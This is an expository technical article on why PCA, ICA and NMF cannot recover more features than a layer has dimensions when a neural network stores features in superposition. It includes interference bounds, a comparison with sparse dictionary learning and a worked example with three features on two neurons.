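# Why PCA, ICA and NMF on neural activations cannot recover superposed features

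## Activations, features and four ways of factorizing them

Principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA) and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) are statistical methods that rewrite a table of measurements as a combination of simpler patterns. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained neural networks compute, apply these methods to a network's activations, the numbers computed by its layers. They hope that each pattern will match one property that the network represents, such as a sentence being in French or a picture showing a dog's nose. In standard use, the methods return at most as many patterns as the layer has dimensions, but many researchers think that networks represent far more properties than that.

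A network passes data through a series of layers. An input is one token (a word fragment) in a language model, or one position of an image in a vision model. For each input, a layer produces a list of d numbers called the activation vector x, where d is the number of dimensions of the layer. In many layers, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, and the d coordinates of such a layer are called its neurons. The most common such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Running N inputs through the network and stacking their activation vectors gives a matrix X with one row per input and d columns, where N is usually much larger than d. The factorization methods use only X, not the network's weights or labels for the inputs.

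### Features that add

Some assumption has to connect these numbers to properties of the input. The usual one is that a layer stores each property, or feature, by adding a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how strongly the feature is present:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ = Wf

Here n is the number of features, fᵢ is the value of feature i on this input, and wᵢ is its feature direction, which is column i of the matrix W. Only the step from feature values to activations is linear. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the features themselves can be very complicated functions of the input. Familiar evidence for the linear assumption comes from arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But researchers have also found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles inside language models,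 which fits the assumption less neatly because a circle is not a single direction with a strength.

The formula allows n to exceed d. Elhage and colleagues call this case superposition, and their superposition hypothesis is that real networks use it. A d-dimensional space can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so when n exceeds d, some feature directions must overlap.

Overlap has a price. Projecting the activation onto the direction of feature i gives

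wᵢ·x = ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ

with the sum running over every feature j other than i. That sum is interference. It stays affordable if the features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs: most terms of the sum then vanish on any given input, and a nonlinear step can cut off the small remainder. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out the smallest case. Two features share one dimension and point opposite ways, so x = f₁ − f₂, and each is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Reading the features as ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) gives the right answer except when both are on and cancel. At p = 0.01 this leaves about 1% of each feature's variance unexplained. The best purely linear readout leaves half of it unexplained, however rare the features are.

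Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. They trained small networks to compress synthetic features into a narrow layer of d dimensions and rebuild them as ReLU(WᵀWf + b), where b is a learned offset. With five dense features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. With five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, it stored all five as a regular pentagon. Networks without the ReLU kept only the d most important features at every level of sparsity, much as PCA would. The experiment is strong evidence that superposition can happen, but weaker evidence about how much of it happens in large models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would generalize, and nobody knows how many features a trained language model has.

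Real features are also correlated. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained similar networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur together in a passage of Wikipedia text. Under tight compression, or with a penalty on large weights, the networks gave overlapping directions to words that occur together. This overlap helped with reconstruction, so that the presence of "December" contributed to reconstructing "Christmas". Interference therefore need not be pure noise, and feature directions in a real model may be closer together than in the toy model's pentagon. The months formed a circle here too, although each month was a separate one-dimensional feature, so at least some of the circles in language models might be compatible with the additive picture.

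### One problem under four sets of rules

All the methods look for an approximate factorization

X ≈ CF

where C has N rows and k columns and F has k rows and d columns. Each row of F is a direction in activation space, and the matching column of C holds its score on every input. A direction together with its scores is one component, and k is the number of components. If features really do add, the ideal answer has the feature directions as the rows of F and the feature values as the entries of C.

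Fit alone does not determine the factorization. For any invertible k-by-k matrix M, the pair CM and M⁻¹F has exactly the same product as C and F, so infinitely many factorizations fit equally well. The methods need a further rule to choose among them. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, wrote a family of concept-finding methods in this form and observed that they "only differ in their constraints". *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) matches those constraints to classical methods, including PCA and NMF. Neither paper lists ICA, but it fits the same form.

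PCA requires perpendicular directions and uncorrelated scores. After subtracting the average activation from every row of X, it solves

minimize ‖X − CF‖² subject to FFᵀ = I and CᵀC diagonal

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The solution is the set of eigenvectors of the covariance matrix XᵀX/N with the largest eigenvalues. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, the next is the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to it, and so on. PCA returns at most d components, because there are no more perpendicular directions to be had, and users often keep far fewer. Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, note a convenient property: asking for one more component leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

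ICA grew out of a different problem, that of separating the voices in a room from the recordings of several microphones. The standard account, by Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, models the data as x = As, where the entries of s are statistically independent sources and A is an unknown square matrix. The method has two steps. The first is whitening, which removes correlations and gives every direction the same variance:

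z = EΛ^(−1/2)Eᵀx

with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix in E and its eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ. After whitening, only a rotation R remains unknown. ICA picks the rotation whose scores look least like a Gaussian bell curve:

maximize Σᵢ J(rᵢ·z) subject to RRᵀ = I

Here rᵢ is row i of R, and J measures distance from a Gaussian. One choice for J is negentropy, the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance minus the entropy of the score. A simpler choice is the absolute value of the excess kurtosis, E[y⁴] − 3 for a score y with mean zero and variance one, which is zero for a Gaussian and large for a variable that is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. By the central limit theorem, mixtures of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian projections should be the unmixed sources. If two or more sources are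 Gaussian, ICA cannot separate them from each other. Standard ICA returns d components, or fewer if the user discards low-variance directions while whitening. With all d components it reproduces X exactly, and its objective depends only on the statistics of the scores.

NMF replaces perpendicularity with a rule about signs:

minimize ‖X − CF‖² subject to C ≥ 0 and F ≥ 0

NMF requires every entry of both factors to be zero or positive, so components can only add. Lee and Seung (2001) contrast this with PCA, whose components rebuild the data partly by cancelling one another. This constraint suits activations taken after a ReLU, which are never negative, and fits the intuition that a feature is either absent or present to some degree. According to *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023), PCA gives dense scores and NMF moderately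 sparse ones, and people find NMF components particularly interpretable, although they rebuild the activations less well than PCA components do. Finding the best factorization is computationally hard in general, so users settle for a local optimum. They also choose the number of components, k, and the components found with k need not appear among those found with k + 1.

The formula for NMF allows k > d, but standard use keeps k below d. Once k reaches d, NMF has a trivial perfect solution, C = X and F = I, in which every component is a single neuron. Beyond that point, quality of fit is no basis for choosing one set of extra components over another.

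Sparse dictionary learning drops both perpendicularity and the sign rule, and charges for activity instead. Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, write it as

minimize ½‖X − CF‖² + λ Σ|cᵢⱼ| subject to every row of F having length at most 1

The rows of F are now the atoms of a dictionary. The penalty, with strength λ, pushes most entries of C to zero, so each activation is represented by a few atoms. Without the limit on atom length, lengthening the atoms and shrinking their coefficients would reduce the penalty without making C sparser. Here k may exceed d, in which case the dictionary is overcomplete. The user sets k, which need not equal the unknown n.

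In interpretability, the usual form of sparse dictionary learning is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one wide hidden layer. It computes the scores for an activation x in one step, as c = ReLU(Ux + b), and reconstructs x as Dc plus a constant, where the columns of D are the atoms. Solving an optimization problem for every input would be slower, and might be a worse guide to what the model being studied can extract from x.

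Hänni and colleagues sort the methods by their assumptions about n, the number of features. PCA and NMF make most sense when n is at most d, the dimension of the activations. Sparse dictionaries make most sense when n is greater than d and few features are active at a time. Choosing a method therefore means guessing whether n exceeds d before analyzing the activations.

### Finding directions and reading values

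"Recovering the features" can mean two things. Direction recovery is finding the vectors wᵢ, up to order and scale. Value recovery is finding how strongly each feature is present on a given input. A common score for value recovery is

Rᵢ² = 1 − E[(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²] / Var(fᵢ)

where f̂ᵢ is the estimate. It equals 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for always guessing the average. For direction recovery, researchers who know the true directions can check how closely the best-matching component lines up with each wᵢ. Shi and colleagues treat the two as separate claims that need separate evidence, and small examples show why.

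If two features in two dimensions have directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 1), the first neuron holds f₁ + f₂ and the second holds f₂. Subtracting the second neuron from the first gives f₁ exactly. This readout uses the vector (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from w₁, the direction along which the network writes the feature. A linear classifier trained to detect feature 1 would therefore recover its value perfectly, but the classifier's weights would not point along w₁. ICA uses one vector to compute each score and another, which the score multiplies, to rebuild x. Only the second, a row of F, estimates wᵢ. PCA uses the same vector for both steps, but it cannot return both (1, 0) and (1, 1) because they are not perpendicular.

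The opposite failure occurs in the one-dimensional case x = f₁ − f₂. Both feature directions are easy to identify, but x = 0 whether both features are on or both are off, so no readout can distinguish these inputs.

Correlations can widen the gap between reading feature values and recovering feature directions. Prieto and colleagues show that if n features vary together so tightly that their covariance matrix has rank d or less, a linear map can read all n values without error from d dimensions. A perfect linear readout of more than d features is therefore possible in principle, even though d components cannot supply more than d separate feature directions.

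### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Interest in these methods comes largely from the observation that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Superposition is one explanation. A simpler one is that the features are perpendicular and no more numerous than the dimensions, but do not line up with the neurons. In some parts of a network, there is little reason to expect them to line up. For example, the coordinate axes have no special role in a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

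Suppose w₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and w₂ = (−1, 1)/√2, which are the neuron axes rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, as they would under superposition. Here, though, w₁·w₂ = 0, so the features do not interfere, and rotating the axes back gives each feature its own coordinate.

Whether a method finds the right rotation depends on what it optimizes and what constraints it imposes. Suppose the features are independent and each is on for 1% of inputs. If both have the same strength, the activations vary equally in every direction, so PCA cannot distinguish the true axes from any others. It would find them if one feature varied more than the other. ICA succeeds even with equal variances because it looks for the least Gaussian directions, which here are the true feature directions. Scores along a true feature direction have a kurtosis of about 95, compared with about 47 along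 either neuron. NMF cannot represent the solution because w₂ has a negative entry. More generally, two non-negative vectors are perpendicular only if they have no neuron in common, so if the features were non-negative and perpendicular, no neuron would be polysemantic.

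## Why d components cannot separate more than d features

The rotated example has two features and two dimensions, so a better choice of axes can give each feature its own coordinate. When the number of features n exceeds the number of dimensions d, no choice of axes can do this, because there are only d components for n features. Taking extra linear readouts of the same activation does not remove this limit.

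### Counting components

PCA and ICA return linearly independent directions, so they can return at most d components, and NMF users choose fewer than d in practice. If a layer stores n features and each component stands for one feature, at least n − d features have no component. For example, if d = 512 and n = 4,096, at least 3,584 features, or seven-eighths of the total, have no component. Collecting more activations or using a better optimizer does not change this limit.

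The features without a component still affect the scores. Suppose a method does as well as it possibly could: it returns the directions of features 1 to d exactly, and those directions are linearly independent. Every remaining direction is then some combination of them, wⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼwᵢ, and the score on component i is

cᵢ = fᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼfⱼ

where j runs over the n − d features left out. Direction recovery is perfect for d features, but any left-out feature with a nonzero aᵢⱼ contaminates the value of feature i whenever it is on. Such a component will look polysemantic even though it points exactly along one feature. Two features with exactly opposite directions are a special case, since one component lines up with both. They still have to share its score.

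Elhage and colleagues point out that, under superposition, finding one feature, removing its direction from the data and searching again does not get around the limit of d features. Projecting out the first feature's direction, w₁, also removes part of every direction that overlaps it. After d rounds, nothing remains of the activations, and n − d features are still missing.

A more promising idea is to run PCA or ICA separately on different kinds of input and pool the results. This can easily give more than d directions, so the counting argument does not rule it out. In some of the toy models, features that tended to occur together ended up perpendicular, so a basis might work well within one narrow kind of input. Elhage and colleagues doubted that this would be enough for safety purposes, where a claim about a model has to hold for all inputs.

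### Extra linear readouts

Suppose, then, that a researcher has one readout vector for every feature, whether from pooled components or from n separately trained linear classifiers. With these vectors as the rows of an n-by-d matrix U, the estimated feature values are

f̂ = Ux = UWf = Mf, where M = UW

The diagonal entry Mᵢᵢ is the gain of readout i, the factor by which it scales its own feature. The off-diagonal entry Mᵢⱼ is the interference from feature j. Reading every combination of feature values perfectly would require M to be the n-by-n identity matrix, which has rank n. But M has rank at most d, because the readouts are computed from the d numbers in x. For the same reason, at least n − d independent changes to the feature values leave x unchanged.

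The rank also sets a minimum amount of interference. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, state the bound and give the standard proof. Set every gain to 1, so that the trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, is n. The trace is never larger than the sum of the singular values, and at most d of those are nonzero, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

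n² = |tr M|² ≤ d‖M‖² = d(n + Σ Mᵢⱼ²)

with the last sum over all i ≠ j. Rearranging, and dividing by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, gives

average of Mᵢⱼ² ≥ (n − d) / (d(n − 1))

The gains have to be fixed because scaling down the whole readout also scales down the interference. For three unit directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, n = 3 and d = 2, so the bound is 1/4. Reading along the directions themselves attains it, since each pair has an inner product of −1/2, whose square is 1/4. Borobia and colleagues scale these three readouts by 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20, which reduces the largest interference to 1/20. This also shrinks the signal, and restoring the gains to 1 brings the interference back to 1/2.

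For n = 4,096 and d = 512, the bound is about 0.0017, or 0.041 as a root mean square. At d = 512, the root-mean-square bound stays below 0.045 however many features the layer stores. Interference from active features adds up, so even overlaps this small can matter. Suppose 20 other features are active, each with value 1. If the signs of the interference terms are effectively random, the total is typically about 0.18, which is 0.041 times the square root of 20. If all 20 terms have the same sign, the total is about 0.83, nearly as large as the signal from an active feature.

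Even interference of 0.18 matters in a layer with thousands of features. If the interference roughly follows a bell curve, about 14 of the 4,076 inactive features will read above 0.5 on a typical input, alongside the 20 that are active.

Linear readouts look even worse when measured by explained variance. A bound in the survey by Shi and colleagues implies that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, linear readouts can explain at most d/n of the variance on average, which is one eighth here. A feature that is on for 20 inputs in 4,096 has a variance of about 0.005, while the interference in its readout has a variance of about 0.034. The feature stands out on the rare inputs where it is on, but the readout also carries noise on all the other inputs. Setting small values to zero would remove most of that noise, but no linear readout can do this.

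A better arrangement of feature directions would not help much. Borobia and colleagues found that randomly chosen directions come within 0.05% of the lower bound on mean squared interference. They also examined 40 published sets of directions from trained models, most of them SAE dictionaries. Even with the best linear readout, these sets had between 0.6% and 20% more interference than the bound.

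The argument above assumes that feature values can vary freely. Prieto and colleagues describe an exception, in which the feature covariance matrix has rank d or less. M is still not the identity, but it only has to act like the identity on the combinations of features that occur. In their solution, the interference on feature i equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, which makes up the amount missing from the feature's own signal. Covariances in real text are only approximately low-rank, so some error remains, but a linear readout of real features may do better than the figures above suggest.

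### Two features on one line

For the earlier case of two features on one line, x = f₁ − f₂, a short calculation shows where the limit on linear readouts comes from. Each feature is on independently with probability p, so each has variance v = p(1 − p). The activation x has variance 2v, and its covariance with f₁ is v. The best linear prediction of f₁ from x therefore explains

v² / (v · 2v) = 1/2

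of the variance, and p has dropped out.

ReLU(x) is wrong only when both features are on, and it explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance of f₁. This fraction is close to 1 for rare features, but it falls to 89% at p = 0.1 and to one half at p = 1/3, where the ReLU no longer has an advantage. ReLU(−x) does the same for f₂.

PCA returns the line itself as its only component here. The score on that component contains nearly all the information about both features, one at each end, and a researcher who looked at the inputs at both ends could find both. But treating the score as the value of a single feature fails.

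Recovering both f₁ and f₂ from the one-dimensional x requires two directions, +1 and −1, and a nonlinear rule for assigning x to one or the other. If the readouts are linear, the two directions give the estimates x and −x, up to scale and offset, and each explains half the variance of its feature. A ReLU with only one direction recovers f₁ well but loses f₂.

### How many dimensions each kind of decoder needs

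Nonlinear decoders depend on sparsity, because different feature values can produce the same activation. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper et al., 2026) illustrates this with color. Red, green and blue are vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, and each color is a weighted sum of the three. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) have the same sum, so no decoder can tell them apart. If at most two primaries can be active at once, only the dark red is possible.

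A sparse decoder has that preference built in. Basis pursuit, one standard version, finds the set of feature values that reproduces x with the smallest sum of absolute values. The sum is 1/3 for the dark red and 7/3 for the salmon, so basis pursuit returns the dark red.

Shi and colleagues' survey compares decoders by the width, or number of dimensions, they need to read n features when at most k are active at once. Its figure for linear decoders comes from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026). The comparison covers the worst case, where the decoder must succeed on every allowed input. Newer results for typical inputs come from Ivanitskiy and colleagues and from *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026). All widths below omit constant factors.

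| Decoder | Inputs it must handle | Dimensions needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every input with at most k active features | Nearly k² log n | Garg and colleagues |
| Linear map, then a bias and ReLU | Every such input, with features on or off | Nearly k² log n | Garg and colleagues |
| Linear map, then a cutoff | Nearly all randomly drawn inputs | k log n | Vompa; Ivanitskiy and colleagues |
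| Sparse optimization | Every input with at most k active features | k log(n/k) | Shi and colleagues |

Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. If k active features all interfere with the same sign, the total interference is about k/√d, so d must grow as k² to keep it below a fixed tolerance. With random signs, the total is only about √(k/d), and d needs to grow only in proportion to k. This difference accounts for the gap between 0.83 and 0.18 in the earlier example.

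Garg and colleagues proved that no choice of directions and linear readouts can do much better in the worst case. A low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a sizeable off-diagonal entry. The same holds for the submatrix for any large enough subset of features, so interfering pairs must be common. A theorem from graph theory then implies that, if d is too small, at least 2k features interfere noticeably with a single readout. At least k of those interfere with the same sign, and an input that activates exactly k of them makes the readout fail. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout does not affect the argument, because neither can reverse which of two inputs gets the higher score.

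So the ReLU that separated the two features on a line fails to separate them in the worst case, which includes the input with both on.

Linear readouts can still be useful. In every row of the table, n appears only inside a logarithm, so even a purely linear decoder can handle a number of features exponential in d if few are active at once and some error is tolerable. Borobia and colleagues distinguish recovering the features' values from detecting which features are active. When n exceeds d, linear readouts can never give all n values exactly for arbitrary combinations of features, but a linear score with a cutoff can sometimes identify the active features perfectly.

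The table is also relevant to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose usual encoder is one linear map followed by a ReLU. Vompa argues that a network may therefore store features too densely for an SAE to recover, even though a decoder that repeatedly corrects its first guess could. Every width in the table assumes that the decoder already has the feature directions, or directions designed to suit it, so the table does not address the separate problem of finding the directions from activations alone.

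### Whether n exceeds d in real networks

The argument rests on the premises that features add along fixed directions and that there are more than d of them. Even where both hold, a basis may still find some features. Borobia and colleagues work out the least interference possible for each feature separately. Define

hᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ

which lies between 0 and 1. The smallest total squared interference in a gain-1 readout of feature i is 1/hᵢ − 1, so a feature with hᵢ = 1 can have a perfect linear readout. The n values of hᵢ always add up to d, which makes d a kind of budget. As many as d − 1 features can have the full value of 1 while the rest crowd into whatever remains. One of the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues consider for three features in two dimensions works this way: one feature gets a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. A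 basis that included the first feature's direction and one perpendicular to it would read that feature exactly.

Whether trained networks have n greater than d is less clear than much of the literature suggests. A common argument, which *Representational Capacity* (2026) repeats, is that researchers extracted millions of interpretable features from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, whose activations have far fewer dimensions, so the features must be in superposition and their directions must be nearly perpendicular. But the user of a sparse dictionary chooses how many atoms it has, and a dictionary with millions of atoms can return millions of directions whatever the layer contains. Many of the atoms are interpretable, which is some evidence for the argument. Yet Shi and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders can score well on standard evaluations while splitting one feature into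 several atoms, so the number of atoms doesn't give the number of features. The directions also don't have to be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues constructed a layer in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel and linear readouts still work.

Polysemantic neurons are also weak evidence of superposition, because both rotated axes and the training process can produce them. Shi and colleagues describe experiments on networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Random starting weights sometimes pushed several features onto the same neuron, and a training penalty favoring sparse activity then kept them there.

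A more intuitive argument is that language models have learned too much to fit in d features. Elhage and colleagues observe that models have learned about people with only a modest public presence, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. This makes a large number of rare features plausible, but it does not show that any one layer stores them all. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), narrow toy networks kept only some of their features even when all were equally important, and wider layers kept more. The data can therefore have many more than n useful properties.

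Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tested the linearity and sparsity premises more directly. They fitted sparse dictionaries to activations and computed a score that approximates the number of active features per input. On synthetic data, the score tracked the true number up to about 20. They then scored the token embeddings of several small language models and every layer of four versions of BERT. The embeddings scored far lower than Gaussian data of the same size, and all the BERT layers were also sparse by this measure, especially the first and last. This is good evidence that activations are close to sparse sums of directions. It does not determine n, because a layer with fewer than d sparse features would also pass the test. The method may also become less reliable when n is much larger than d, since sums of so many features start to look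 Gaussian.

The number of features, n, may not be well defined, because a larger dictionary can often describe the same activations with fewer atoms per input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a partial answer using an analogy with vocabulary. Under its conditions, any vocabulary with one word fewer that still describes every situation perfectly must use twice as many words for some situation. If real features met those conditions, the size of the dictionary would not be arbitrary, because removing even one atom would make the description of some input noticeably less sparse.

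Hänni and colleagues took seriously the possibility that there are few features, and gave it more space than superposition, which they thought other researchers already covered well. If the number of features n is smaller than d, then hundreds of thousands of activation vectors should all lie in a space of only n dimensions, apart from noise. Data without special structure would not do that, so a good fit from a small number of components is some evidence that there are few features. It is not conclusive, because the strongly correlated features in Prieto and colleagues' work would produce the same pattern with n greater than d.

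Hänni and colleagues proposed five experiments to tell the two cases apart:

- Reset the weights on either side of one layer and retrain them with the rest of the network fixed. Check whether singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, finds the same features again, and whether a sparse autoencoder does.
- Repeat this with a wider layer, and see which kind of method finds the narrow layer's features among the main features of the wide one.
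- Train pairs of networks that differ only in a filter, which keeps the largest few activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If the filter forces features to line up with neurons, the two networks should perform similarly only when n is at most d.
- Train a sparse autoencoder twice on the same activations and compare the results, or plant random directions in its dictionary and see whether training switches them off.
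- Train an autoencoder that exempts fewer than d of its hidden units from the sparsity penalty, and check whether its features are easier to interpret than those of a fully sparse or fully dense one.

The filter experiment is the only one that compares n with d directly, and it depends on the filter forcing features onto neurons. The retraining experiments mostly measure how stable each method is instead. Singular value decomposition could be stable just because a few directions carry most of the variance, whatever the features are. A sparse autoencoder could be unstable because the many features do not exist, or only because training found a poor solution. Shi and colleagues list instability between training runs among the known problems of sparse dictionaries, so the retraining comparison does not clearly support the many-features view.

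The partly sparse autoencoder allows for a layer in which some features are active on most inputs and many more are rarely active. In such a layer, PCA might recover the frequent features well but miss nearly all the rare ones. Shi and colleagues suggest testing the claim that n exceeds d by showing that a stated decoder can read back more than d features from the layer, each to a stated accuracy, which is a stricter test than labeling neurons or atoms.

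## A worked example with three features and two neurons

On real activations nobody knows the true features, so it is hard to see what a factorization does with the ones it has no room for. A layer with two neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it stores three features with the directions

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (1, 1)/√2

and call their values f₁, f₂ and f₃. Since 1/√2 is about 0.71, the two neurons hold

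x₁ = f₁ + 0.71f₃ and x₂ = f₂ + 0.71f₃

The features are independent, and each equals 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. They therefore have the same variance and kurtosis, and differ only in direction.

The activations contain enough information to recover all three features. Each of the eight on/off combinations produces a different activation vector, so a lookup table could read all three values without error. The failures below come from what the methods can express and what they optimize.

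### PCA finds the axis of symmetry

Each feature adds its own variance along its own direction. In units of one feature's variance, the covariance matrix is

aaᵀ + bbᵀ + ccᵀ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]] + [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]]

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (2, 2), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). These two vectors are therefore the eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 2 and 1. Scaled to length 1, they give the scores

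- first component: (x₁ + x₂)/√2 = 0.71f₁ + 0.71f₂ + f₃
- second component: (x₁ − x₂)/√2 = 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂

The first component of PCA recovers the direction of c exactly, but c supplies only half the variance of that component's score. An input with a and b on and c off scores 1.41, while an input with only c on scores 1. The second component is the difference between a and b, and c has no effect on it.

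Even the match with c is partly luck. If c had only 1% of the variance of the other two features, the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix would still be (1, 1). The first component would therefore still point exactly along c, though c would account for only about 1% of the variance of the component's score. The component follows the diagonal about which the data are symmetric, and c happens to lie on that diagonal.

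### ICA finds two mixtures

ICA begins by whitening, which here means dividing each PCA score by the square root of its eigenvalue:

z₁ = 0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂ + 0.71f₃ and z₂ = 0.71f₁ − 0.71f₂

The coefficients give the feature directions after whitening: (0.5, 0.71) for a, (0.5, −0.71) for b and (0.71, 0) for c. Features a and b have an inner product of −0.25 and a squared length of 0.75 each, so the cosine of the angle between them is −1/3 and the angle is about 109.5 degrees. They were perpendicular before whitening. Feature c adds variance along the diagonal, so whitening shrinks the data in that direction, which widens the angle between a and b. ICA then looks for two perpendicular directions, so it cannot match both a and b.

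The usual justification for whitening assumes a square mixing matrix, but the matrix here has two rows and three columns. Hyvärinen and Oja show that the whitened mixing matrix times its transpose is the identity matrix, which means its rows are perpendicular. If the matrix is square, its columns are perpendicular too, so only a rotation is left to find. In this example, the columns, which are the feature directions, are not perpendicular.

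Two rules that Hyvärinen and Oja give for kurtosis make it possible to find the rotation by hand. The kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by α multiplies its kurtosis by α⁴. (Both rules use the version of kurtosis that is not divided by the squared variance, also called the fourth cumulant.) If the features are rescaled to variance 1, a score αf₁ + βf₂ + γf₃ therefore has α⁴ + β⁴ + γ⁴ times the kurtosis of a single feature. Suppose the first ICA direction makes an angle θ with the z₁ axis and the second is perpendicular to it. Adding up both components gives a total of

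1.03 − 0.16 cos 4θ

times the kurtosis of one feature. This is largest at θ = 45 degrees, where the scores are

- first component: 0.85f₁ − 0.15f₂ + 0.50f₃
- second component: −0.15f₁ + 0.85f₂ + 0.50f₃

One component responds mainly to feature a and the other to feature b, and both respond to c at 0.50. Each has a kurtosis of about 56, compared with 95 for a pure feature. The PCA axes, at θ = 0, have the lowest total kurtosis of any rotation.

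Some ICA programs find one component at a time. On this data, the first component would be a score with coefficients of 0.86 on a, −0.23 on b and 0.45 on c, or its mirror image. The second would be limited to what is left, with coefficients of −0.06 on a, 0.83 on b and 0.55 on c. If the ICA model held, both kinds of program would give the same answer.

Looking for more peaks would not turn up c. According to Hyvärinen and Oja, when the ICA model holds, kurtosis has one peak for every source, not counting changes of sign. Here, the three features produce only two peaks, one near a and one near b. Kurtosis is lowest of all in the direction that responds most strongly to c, because a and b both contribute equally to it and make the score more Gaussian. When the model fails, Hyvärinen and Oja write, ICA returns projection pursuit directions, along which the data look unusually non-Gaussian. These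 directions can be worth examining even if they aren't sources.

The data still determine the direction of c. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, cite a theorem that if the sources are independent, none is Gaussian and no two directions lie on the same line, the distribution of x determines all the directions, up to order and scale, even when n exceeds d. The theorem does not extend to the values of the sources. Its conclusion can also fail when one source is Gaussian. Using the same three directions as here, apart from the length of c, Wang and Seigal construct sources for which replacing (1, 1) by (1, 2) leaves the distribution of x unchanged. No feature in the present example is Gaussian, so standard ICA misses c because it assumes a square mixing matrix, which has only two columns here.

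### NMF with two components

Neither neuron's activation is ever negative, so NMF applies. NMF's scores and components cannot be negative, so every activation must lie in the cone between the two component directions, and that cone must lie inside the positive quadrant. Activations lie along the quadrant's horizontal edge when only a is on and along its vertical edge when only b is on. The cone must therefore be the entire quadrant, so the two components must be a and b.

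NMF's trivial solution has one component per neuron, and here it is also the only solution with zero reconstruction error. The scores are f₁ + 0.71f₃ and f₂ + 0.71f₃. An input with c alone scores 0.71 on both components, as if a and b were each present at reduced strength.

NMF finds a and b when k = 2, but when k = 1 it finds c, because the best single direction is (1, 1)/√2. This is an extreme case of the dependence on k that Hänni and colleagues warned about.

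The table compares the two-component results. The last column gives the share of the score's variance that comes from the feature named beside it. This share equals R² for predicting that feature from the score.

| Component | Response to a | Response to b | Response to c | Nearest feature direction | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | c, exact | 50% (c) |
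| PCA 2 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | a or b, 45° away | 50% (a or b) |
| ICA 1 | 0.85 | −0.15 | 0.50 | a, 10° away | 73% (a) |
| ICA 2 | −0.15 | 0.85 | 0.50 | b, 10° away | 73% (b) |
| NMF 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.71 | a, exact | 67% (a) |
| NMF 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | b, exact | 67% (b) |

NMF gets the directions of a and b exactly right, but ICA estimates their values better even though its directions are 10 degrees off. ICA's estimate of a subtracts a little of the second neuron from the first. This removes some of c, which raises both neurons, but lets in a little of b, which is why the estimate has a small negative response to b. The best linear readout is only slightly better, explaining 75% of the variance of each of a and b, and 50% of the variance of c, which the first PCA component already achieves. These three shares add up to 2, the number of dimensions, as the budget in the previous section requires.

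All three methods reconstruct the activations perfectly, and so do the raw neurons. Any two directions that are not on the same line can reconstruct every point in a plane if negative scores are allowed, and the two NMF directions reconstruct these activations without negative scores. Zero reconstruction error in this example is therefore no evidence that a method has found the features. More data would not change the results, because the calculations already use the exact statistics of the features.

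### A third component for NMF

PCA and ICA have no third component to offer in two dimensions, but NMF does. An obvious hope is that, with three components, NMF will return a, b and c. That is indeed an exact solution, but so is

x = (f₁ + εf₃)a + f₂b + f₃(c − εa)

for every ε between 0 and 0.71. The formula takes a little of a away from the third direction and puts the same amount back through the first score. Nothing becomes negative and the error stays at zero. As ε grows, the third direction turns steadily away from c, and at ε = 0.71 it has become a second copy of b.

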